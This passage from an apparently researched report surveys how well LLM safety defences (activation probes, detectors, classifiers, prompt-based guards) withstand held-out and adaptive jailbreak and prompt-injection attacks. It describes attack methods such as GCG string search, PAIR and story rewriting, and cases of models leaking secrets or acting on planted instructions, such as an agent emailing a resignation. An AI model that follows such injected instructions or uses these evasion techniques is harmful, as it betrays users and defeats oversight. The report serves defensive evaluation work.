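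On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, the average gap was 12.5 percentage points, which is larger than the overall figure, so datasets made up of one class can't fully explain the gap either. A probe can also learn patterns within a mixed dataset, such as a template used only for the attacks.

Fomin tried seven corrections, and none came close to removing the gap.

| Correction | Change in the score on left-out datasets (percentage points) |
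|---|---:|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, but in inverse proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
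| Remove 22 dataset-dependent features (tested on Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The second correction lowered the score by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 directions at random changed it by only 0.02 points. The particular directions it removed must therefore have helped the probe recognise attacks as well as datasets. The effects on individual datasets were much larger. The probe gained 21 points on one set of malicious emails and lost 34 points on InjecAgent. Fomin did not try every setting, and training against a second classifier in particular gave unstable results, so a better correction might exist. For now, the most reliable remedy is to report the lower score.

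*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined what probes learn. Each probe was trained on one harmless dataset and one malicious one, using models from Google, Meta and Alibaba with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was at least 98% on held-back examples from the same two datasets, but detection rates on HarmBench and AdvBench ranged from 0% to 43%. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious dataset, detected less than 1% of either benchmark.

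A probe that had learned nothing would flag requests at random and catch some of the harmful ones, so a probe that scores near zero must have learned something that systematically marked the new harmful requests as harmless. One plausible explanation is that it learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. The harmless training data consisted of instructions, while the harmful data, judging by its name, consisted of questions. Such a probe would pass any harmful request phrased as an instruction.

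Several experiments support the idea that the probes learn phrasing. A far simpler classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, did nearly as well as the probes when training and test data came from the same sources. Wang, Wei and colleagues also had a language model replace the dangerous words in harmful requests while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a weapon became a question about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions. When a model rephrased the same questions, the false alarms mostly disappeared. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of another set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as questions about "killing" a computer process.

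When asked directly whether each prompt was harmful, three of the models were right at least 96% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The information the probes needed was therefore available, and the weakness was in what these small classifiers learned from a narrow set of examples.

The experiment was harsher than most real training because it used only one dataset on each side, so a probe could not learn from the data which difference between them mattered. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, compared with at most 42% and 29% for the probes in *False Sense of Security*. The studies differ in other ways too, but varied training data probably helped. Both tested mostly unfamiliar data, with no attacker responding to the defence, and neither HarmBench nor AdvBench requires any jailbreak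 technique. Much of the failure therefore occurred without any change in the attacks themselves.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Inputs to real products change in ways that public datasets don't capture. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed. The researchers trained their probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations. They held three kinds of attack out of both the training data and the data used to set thresholds: requests buried in very long inputs, published jailbreaks, and requests that another model had rewritten as stories. They also held out very long harmless inputs, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

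The table shows how often several detectors were wrong. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash were trained on data that included short attacks, though not the ones in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model that was given written instructions but no training for this task.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
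|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple probe, averaging over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, giving some tokens more weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling probe, taking the highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
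| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging causes the failure on long inputs, because a harmful request of 50 tokens hardly affects an average over a million. A probe that uses the highest score avoids this problem, but any of the million tokens can set off a false alarm, and this probe flagged most of the harmless inputs. The rolling probe avoids both problems reasonably well. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

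No detector was best on every kind of input, and unfamiliar kinds were not always harder than familiar ones. The rolling probe missed 8.6% of plain short attacks but only 2.4% of the same kind of request with a published jailbreak added, perhaps because jailbreaks often look strange. But it missed 42.5% of the story attacks, so testing it only on held-out published jailbreaks would have made it seem very good at detecting new attacks.

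Google's long inputs were also a less independent test than the training data alone suggest. The rolling probe was trained on no long inputs, but Kramár and colleagues designed it because earlier probes had failed on them. Any held-out class loses some of its value once a team begins to fix the failures it reveals. The 3.0% is good evidence that the team solved this known problem, but weaker evidence of how the probe would handle a change nobody has anticipated.

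### Whether later attacks recombine earlier ones

So far, attempts to stop new attacks by training on old ones have had discouraging results. This approach would be more promising if new attacks mostly reused parts of old ones, and Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that they do. The team collected 32 papers on jailbreaks published between November 2022 and November 2024, and used language models to extract the "skills" in each attack, such as presenting a harmful request as academic research. This produced 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates, which the team compressed to about 397 basic ones.

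The team built a dictionary of basic skills from attacks published before 15 August 2024, then checked how well combinations of them could reconstruct the skills in later attacks. Five to seven old skills were usually enough to reconstruct a later one. Reconstruction quality rose as the dictionary drew on more attacks and then levelled off. The team reads this as a sign that new papers were adding less and less that was new.

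There are good reasons to doubt that this holds for attacks in general. The later papers cover only about three months. Researchers in a young field read one another's work, attack the same few models and compare results on the same benchmarks, so their papers probably resemble each other more than they resemble what a criminal will try in two years. An attacker who finds a truly different attack also has a reason not to publish it. The papers concern only jailbreaks, so they can't show whether the many agent techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in 2025 and 2026 are recombinations too.

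The measure of novelty is weaker still. Language models wrote the descriptions of the skills, and a model will tend to describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar terms. "Framing a request as legitimate" could cover a great many attacks that share few features a detector could use. There are also about 80 billion ways to choose 5 skills from the dictionary's 397, so at least one combination will probably come close to any given description. A useful control would be to test whether the old skills reconstruct descriptions of ordinary persuasive writing, or of attacks from an unrelated field, just as well.

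A training experiment provides more convincing evidence because it measures what models do instead of how another model describes an attack. Dabas and colleagues trained two small open models on many combinations of the old skills. The models resisted later attacks better, including some spread over several turns, without refusing many more harmless requests. Covering more skills also helped in a way that adding more examples of the same skills did not. These results support training on varied combinations, but they don't establish that the supply of new skills is running out. Even if it is, a new combination of old skills could still get past a defence trained on each one separately.

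### Near-perfect scores on held-out classes

Some recent papers report much better results on attacks outside the training data. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that strengthens or weakens some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of the text. The team trained it on as few as 30 examples, half of them harmful. The harmful ones were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and outputs of GCG, a program that searches for a string of text that will make a model comply. They then tested it on nine types of attack, six of which were not in the training data. The five defended models rejected an average of 96.6% of attacks after training on 30 examples and 99.1% after training on 120.

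These are refusal rates, and the models already refused 71% of the attacks without any defence. The improvement is still large, especially for the weaker models. With 30 training examples, for instance, OpenChat-3.5 refused 92% of attacks, up from 43%, while still answering 98% of ordinary harmless requests.

Five of the six "unseen" types work like GCG, using the target model's internals to search for an effective string, and one of these five is an extension of GCG from the same paper. The sixth, PAIR, has a second language model write a jailbreak and keep revising it. Here are the results for OpenChat-3.5 with 30 training examples.

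| Attack | In training? | Rejected without the defence | Rejected with AttentionSwitch |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GCG | Yes | 35% | 95% |
| Five other string-search attacks | No | 28% to 52% | 91% to 97% |
| PAIR | No | 30% | 82% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Yes | 49% | 74% |

The defence did better on the five unseen relatives of GCG than on human-written jailbreaks, which were in its training data. Human-written jailbreaks vary a lot, and five training examples can't cover much of that variety. With 120 training examples in total, the rate rose to 94% for human-written jailbreaks and 92% for PAIR. For this defence, an attack's resemblance to GCG predicted the defence's success better than whether that kind of attack was in the training set. Obidov and colleagues have good evidence that their method carries over from one string-search attack to others, and some evidence, from PAIR alone,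 that it carries over to other kinds of attack.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects users trying to extract an application's system prompt. It links similar queries from the same session into a network, then classifies the network by the arrangement and strength of its links. The team left each of four families of attack out of training in turn and tested AdvGuard on the one left out. It caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms.

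The four families come from different research groups and generate their queries by different methods, including rewording, random mutation and a trained attack agent. But the team used them all for the same purpose, and they all send many related queries. AdvGuard's network classifier uses only the pattern of similarity between queries, not their wording, so it can't detect most of the differences between the families. Leaving one out removes a method of writing queries but keeps the pattern that the classifier depends on. Relying on that pattern is sensible, because a fifth method may well share it, but the test couldn't show what happens when the pattern is missing. Nayan and colleagues expect trouble with very short sessions and with queries that are heavily disguised or varied in style.

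The held-out test was also easier than the main one. It used ready-made networks, about half of them from attacks. In the main test, attacks made up a tenth of a mixed stream of queries, and AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of them, with up to 3.4% false alarms. AdvGuard did better on the supposedly unfamiliar attack families than in the main test, which suggests that the setting mattered more than the novelty of the attacks.

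The results of AttentionSwitch and AdvGuard are compatible with those of the pessimistic studies. Fomin and *False Sense of Security* changed the source, topic and style of the data, and detectors that relied on those features failed. AttentionSwitch and AdvGuard mostly changed the program that generated the attack and kept the features the defence relied on. A buyer needs to know which kind of change is likely in the product's own traffic.

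### What makes an attack class new

An attack class is new to a defence if nothing that the developers used to train, tune or choose the defence works in the same way. This is stricter than requiring only that the class be absent from the training data, since it also rules out Google's long inputs once the team had redesigned its probe around them. It does not require the class to be new to the world. A held-out test can only use attacks that already exist, so it uses attacks that are new to the defence as a stand-in for those that nobody has invented.

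Holding out a kind of attack requires deciding which attacks work "in the same way", and catalogues don't settle this because they group attacks by different criteria. A developer who held out everything ATLAS calls indirect prompt injection could still train on EchoLeak, which MITRE filed under another heading.

A test can include familiar material even when a defence's training data contains no attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector built using only harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, so every jailbreak is new to it. But the test jailbreaks were built from requests in AdvBench, which the paper also names as a possible source of the plain harmful requests. If the two sets overlap, the attacks are new to the detector in form but not in subject.

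That detector's public release includes twelve jailbreak families, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) shows that a family can be much narrower than its label suggests. In one family, all the prompts contained essentially the same harmful request and differed mainly in the string added at the end, so a detector could score well by recognising a single topic. The researchers therefore built a replacement with 850 different requests. The twelve families could also be counted as nine, because three use the same persuasion method with different models writing the text, and two others both have a language model refine the attack repeatedly.

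The number of classes is the real sample size for any claim about new classes. AdvGuard's test had about 2,000 cases for each family left out, but only four families. Suppose, generously, that these four were a random sample of all present and future attack classes, and that a defence stopped every one. If a fraction p of all classes could beat the defence, the chance of meeting none of them in four draws would be (1 − p)^4, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 53%. Four successes out of four are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a defence that half of all classes can beat. If the defence stopped every class, the limit on p would be 28% with nine classes and 22% with twelve, so merging a few families changes the conclusion even if every test result stays the same. The defence would have to stop 59 out of 59 classes to bring the limit below 5%.

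However, known classes are not a random sample. Researchers thought of them, found them worth publishing and could reproduce them, often because the attacks worked on models that were easy to obtain. No calculation can correct for this, because nobody knows how the missing classes differ from the known ones. Adding held-out examples makes the score for a known class more precise but does not solve this problem.

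Failing a held-out test can still count heavily against a defence, because it shows a weakness to a known class of attack that attackers could already use. Developers can make the test harder to pass by luck by fixing the rule for dividing attacks into classes before they see any results, holding data back in more than one way, and publishing the result for the worst class beside the average. They can also choose classes that lack whatever the defence relies on, such as extraction attempts with dissimilar queries for AdvGuard, or long requests for a probe trained on short ones.

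## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

A held-out test is still a static test, because the tester fixes the attacks before examining the defence. Real attackers can watch how a defence responds and change the attack, and in an adaptive test the tester does the same. Many defences that scored very well on static tests have failed adaptive ones. How much these failures matter in practice depends on how much effort the successful attacks took, which is harder to measure than whether they worked.

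### Why a static test gives only a lower bound

In the invented test of the recruiting system, planted instructions succeeded on 12 of 200 goals, or 6%. A determined applicant could reuse any attack from that test or write a new one. If T is the set of attacks in the test and A is the set of all attacks the applicant could make, then T is part of A, and so

share of goals that some attack in T achieves ≤ share of goals that some attack in A achieves

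The left side is the 6%. The test puts no limit on the right side, which could be 7% or 100%.

The bound holds only if the judge was right about the 12 successes and real attackers could carry out the attacks in the test. An outsider, for example, may be unable to use an attack that requires access to the model's internals. The bound also describes the best possible attacker. Most applicants would probably copy a trick they had read about, and they might succeed less than 6% of the time.

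Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adopt it so that a test measures the strength of the defence and not the limitations of the attacker. The assumption is also realistic, because companies publish their methods, employees change jobs, and an attacker can learn a lot about a filter by seeing what it blocks. One defence that the team tested depends on information hidden from the attacker. Secrecy helped only a little, since attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it.

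### From image classifiers to language models

Static tests had already misled researchers working on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Leading conferences published many defences against this, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered images. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images didn't help much. Training gave meaningful protection only when it included a search for new attacks against the classifier as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

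Defending image classifiers was also an easier problem to study. The attacker could change each pixel only slightly, any wrong label counted as success, and programs were better than people at finding the worst cases. Even so, Rando and colleagues consider the problem largely unsolved after a decade of work. With language models, the attacker can type anything, whether an attack succeeded is often a matter of judgement, and skilled people still find attacks that automated searches miss.

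In a paper published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences add protective instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, use a separate detector, or rely on hidden information. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. PIGuard, a detector that held up better than most, still failed 71% of the time. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, so the high success rates aren't due to a lenient judge.

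The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. The team chose the attack most likely to work against each defence, assumed plenty of computing power, and sometimes had more feedback than a product would give an outsider. It also followed each original paper's test procedure, so the twelve results don't rank the defences. The study does show that a score near zero on a static test is almost no evidence of how a defence will fare against a skilled and well-equipped attacker. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

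### One round against fifteen

An attacker with far fewer resources can also gain a lot by adapting. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested language models against one another in 21 scenarios, most of them involving prompt injection or leaks of private data. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, but the defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones. Each attacker met each defender five times in every scenario, for a total of 945 battles.

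| Defender | Attack success in round 1 | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost perfect. Attack success rates were still rising at round 15, so more rounds would probably have pushed them higher.

The team ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios to separate learning from the effect of repeated attempts. Both groups of attackers had 15 attempts, but only one group could see its earlier attempts. That group won 13 of 36 battles, and the other won none. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that most of the gain in those scenarios came from adapting.

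The exact percentages are less certain than the contrast between one round and 15. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds, slightly higher than the figures in the table. A broader rule for spotting leaked information raises the rates to 15.2% for Opus, 10.8% for GPT-5.4 and 22.2% for Gemini. Under this rule, Opus does worse than GPT-5.4. The defenders had no working tools, so the attacks led to forbidden text or decisions rather than completed actions.

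Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses, which the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 battles, and Gemini in 3 of 60. When the attacker claimed false authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 battles and Opus in none. A company choosing between these models would need to know which failure would harm it more.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simple defence, a paragraph telling the model which parts of its input to trust. Across six scenarios, it cut successful attacks from 110 of 270 battles to 70. Nasr and colleagues had raised attack success above 95% against two defences that also work through the prompt. The two findings are compatible because a defence can hinder an attacker with 15 attempts and still fail against one with a large budget. Against the weaker attacker, the paragraph eliminated successful attacks in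 two scenarios but made no difference to the leaking of secrets.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

If a determined enough attacker can beat most defences, it is useful to measure how much work that takes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this by having experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that they found one in every system they tested, but that the effort varied widely. For two leading systems released six months apart, finding a jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second.

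The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, whereas the 7-hour one required a new attack. Effort is a limited measure because an attack can take a long time to find and very little to reuse, so the effort needed to beat a defence may fall sharply as soon as someone publishes or sells a method. On the other hand, AISI's testers are experts, and a novice would probably need much longer to find the same attack.

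The improvement was also narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards. Buyers therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model is safer, or that strong protection on one subject extends to others. More recent testing produced a similar result. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

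An attacker's effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the team ran, and the team found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. A static test might have missed this difference if all four models refused plain requests. The $14,000 estimate depends on the skill of these testers, however, and a better attacker might spend less.

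Companies also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such tests of detectors that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives results for a later system.

| System tested | Participants | Approximate hours | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prototype | 183 | over 3,000 | 0 |
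| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | 3,700 | 1 |
| Later system | not given | over 1,700 | 0 so far |

The prototype also refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run. Anthropic's public demonstration lasted a week. Nobody got through all eight of its questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it would have reported that nobody had got through all eight.

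These totals are compatible. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 3,000 hours would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. The demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours is well below that limit. For the later system, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak rules out only rates above about one per 570 hours, so the hours alone don't show that it is stronger. The rate isn't actually constant, since people learn and some are much better than others. Better evidence for the later system is that testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, while the system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in real use.

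In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack had defeated Constitutional Classifiers. Thousands of hours of human attempts to break the classifiers had therefore been a poor guide to how well they would withstand a different kind of attacker.

Bounties are becoming permanent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). If the reward went unclaimed, that would be encouraging only if many capable people had tried for it. The reward is also a poor guide to the price of an attack, since a criminal may value a working jailbreak at much more or much less.

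### Whether costs, bans and layers are enough

Real attackers have limited time and money, and most defences do not need to stop everyone. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US advocacy group ARI, argues that security should make attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that attackers give up or fail. This is a good reason not to conclude from Nasr and colleagues' results that defences are useless. A job applicant won't spend $14,000 to improve a CV's score, but a group planning a serious crime might, and a group that sells access to jailbroken models could spread the cost over many customers. How difficult a defence should make an attack therefore depends on what the attack is worth to the attacker.

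Delay can be valuable in itself. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems give governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. This benefit is temporary and depends on the most capable systems having those safeguards.

A company can also ban people who keep triggering its filters. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 10% chance of passing a filter, and the company closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. The attacker has about an 88% chance of getting through before the account is closed. If the company adds a second filter that also misses 10% of attempts, and the two filters make mistakes independently, each attempt has a 1% chance of passing both and the attacker's overall chance falls to about 18%. With five accounts, it rises to about 63%. Multiple filters and bans therefore work much better together than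 separately, but only if it is hard to open new accounts.

Anthropic says its public demonstration was easier than a real attack in this respect, because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who repeatedly triggered them. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was good enough, which a criminal would lack. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now lists testing the company's monitoring among its aims. After its automated attack succeeded, AISI likewise recommended looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

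*Adaptive Adversaries* offers some experimental support for this. On three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and in 17 of 54 when it did. When the attacker had instructions better suited to a defender with memory, success fell further, to 8 of 54. An attacker can avoid a model's memory by opening a new conversation, so the operator would have to link conversations to get this benefit.

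Account bans do much less against indirect prompt injection. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page may have no account with the company whose agent reads it, and can practise on a separate copy of the product. Models with downloadable weights give even less protection, because attackers can experiment privately for as long as they like and remove the filters.

It is also optimistic to treat the two filters in the example as independent, because an attacker who adapts will look for inputs that pass both. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones. Anthropic had more success combining two detectors that work differently. One reads the model's internal activations, the other reads the conversation, and each catches some attacks that the other misses.

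Limits on permissions have the best chance of withstanding an adaptive attacker because they don't need to recognise an attack. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a system with two protections, a mathematically proved limit on its authority and a defence whose strength could only be measured. Against an adaptive attacker, the limit held in every group of attacks, while the measured defence weakened modestly from its score of 94% against fixed attacks. The attacker was a single mid-sized model, so the test alone would be weak evidence for the limit. The proof is more convincing because it also covers attacks that nobody tried. However, it holds only if the software matches its assumptions, and it covers only what the limit forbids.

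### Comparing adaptive tests and interpreting failed attacks

The score from an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defence. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attack success against Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.9% with GPT-5.4 as the attacker, 6.7% with Gemini and 14.3% with another copy of Opus. Two companies could therefore test the same model honestly and publish results that differ by a factor of about five. Human testers also vary, and they improve with practice, so a system may seem weaker just because they attacked it second.

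Tests also measure different things. AISI's 7 hours can't be compared with the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's demonstration, because the first figure is for experts who regularly break safeguards and the second is the total time of everyone who took part. The two tests also used different systems, questions and definitions of success. Outsiders can't repeat a test if the testers withhold the attack or the company has since changed the model.

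Saving the successful attacks helps only partly. Jain and colleagues replayed attacks from 62 successful battles three times against each of the three models. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, so results vary from run to run even with identical inputs. They worked in only 12% of trials against the other two models, so attacks developed against one model are a poor test of another. A developer could replay them against its own model, see almost all of them fail, and learn very little about how the model would do against an attacker who had adapted to it.

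A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because it shows only that a particular attacker, with a particular budget and level of access, did not find a way through. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded every time. Someone relying on the automated attack alone would have judged a breakable defence secure in the remaining 31% of cases.

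A failed attack is better evidence for a defence when the attacker was clearly capable of succeeding. The simplest check is to run the same attack with the defence switched off. If it still fails, the attacker was too weak or the test was faulty, and the failure is no evidence for the defence. An attacking model may also refuse to write some attacks, which Jain and colleagues list as a limitation of their benchmark. A developer can get stronger evidence from failed attacks by giving skilled outsiders full details of the defence, paying them to break it, and publishing how long they tried and how their success changed with more effort.

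## Updating a defence after a new attack is reported

Skilled attackers eventually get past most defences, so developers need a quick way to repair a defence after it fails. Companies have published much more about how they make these repairs than about how well the repairs work. Most of the detailed measurements come from academic tests on older jailbreaks.

### From the report to a first block

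The developer first has to confirm that the attack works. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. Reports come from Google's own testers, automated attack tools, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team.

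A quick check can wrongly dismiss a serious attack. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws. It first thought they were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections, but then combined them with a prompt injection and got past those protections about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

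Next, the developer works out how widely the attack applies and which part of the system failed. A catalogue entry or one of MITRE's rapid investigations may show that the technique also works on other products. The part that failed determines the repair. Between May and August 2025, the UK's AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further. A few were configuration faults that let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation, and retraining a classifier does little to fix a fault that keeps text from reaching it.

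The developer can then block the attack while working on a better repair. Google keeps some defences as settings in a central policy engine. These settings determine, for example, when to ask the user for confirmation, which links to remove, and which tools Gemini may use one after another. Staff can change these settings, or add a rule that matches the text of the reported attack, faster than they can retrain a model. Gavish calls these changes "point fixes".

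An attacker can get past a rule that matches text by rewording the attack. Rewording does not get past a rule that forbids an action, such as sending an email straight after reading an outside document, but this kind of rule can block legitimate work.

### Retraining the detector or the model

A lasting repair has to work on versions of the attack that nobody has reported yet. Google therefore uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of each new attack, and keeps some of them out of training for use in testing. Staff retrain the detectors, rewrite the instructions of any defences that are language models, and train Gemini to ignore the new attacks. They then run simulated attacks on the products with and without the improved defence. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no success rates or repair times.

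The detector is usually the quickest of these to update. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A detector can be far smaller. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor can retrain from its base model in about six hours on eight processors. A new detector also needs less testing, because it can only change what the system blocks or flags, while retraining the main model could change any of its answers.

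Some detectors need no retraining. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber's customer-facing agents use. It is a general language model that reads a written list of what the agent may and may not do, so staff can update it by editing the list.

This advantage is smaller for detectors that read the main model's internal activations, because a new version of the model can change those activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies what happens when a company updates the model but keeps the old detector and its threshold. The company can check for false alarms by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many the detector flags. This check needs no new labels because the company already knows the prompts are harmless.

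Companies retrain the main model when the attack is serious enough. In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained model for the agent in its Atlas browser, along with stronger safeguards around it. The company had used an automated attacker, a language model that learns from its successes and failures, to find a new class of prompt injection. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the automated attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which real attackers cannot. This should help OpenAI find some attacks before they do, but the company published no attack success rates from before and after the update.

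Outsiders had already found attacks on Atlas without OpenAI's attacker. When the browser launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief described systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns, but Fortune (2025) reported that users were already sharing prompt injections that worked on the browser.

Developers disagree somewhat about the best way to find new injections. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* says that human experts consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks, and that the company's own testers probe its browser agent continuously. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. Both can be true, which is a reason to use both methods. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* calls prompt injection "a moving target", and OpenAI thinks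 it is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Releasing the update

To limit the damage from a bad update, Uber's staff never edit the list in use. They change a copy and test it on three sets of examples: clear cases that any version should get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of real traffic. The tests exclude the examples that prompted the change. Pal and colleagues also keep near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign together, so that one isn't used to write the update while another is in the test.

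If the copy passes and a reviewer approves it, Uber first runs it in "shadow mode", where it classifies real traffic but blocks nothing. Staff look at the cases where its decisions differ from the current version's. A difference doesn't show which version is wrong, so someone has to judge a sample before Uber can calculate an error rate. Uber then turns on blocking for a limited share of traffic and restores the old version if results get worse.

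The new version protects nobody while staff are watching it in shadow mode, which is a problem when the attack is already spreading. This is another reason to put a narrow block in place first.

### How quickly a fixed detector gets worse

To measure how fast a detector goes out of date, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked them by hand.

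The other 3,000 jailbreaks simulate what people might have used. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The team took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of the site and drew ten for each day, sometimes favouring the most popular and sometimes those gaining votes fastest. It then attached a different harmful request to each one.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The team compared it with a second detector that they retrained every week. Each week, the current version labelled the new queries as jailbreaks or harmless, and the team trained the next version on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. This method used no human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the average share of jailbreaks missed from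 about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on human labels instead did no better.

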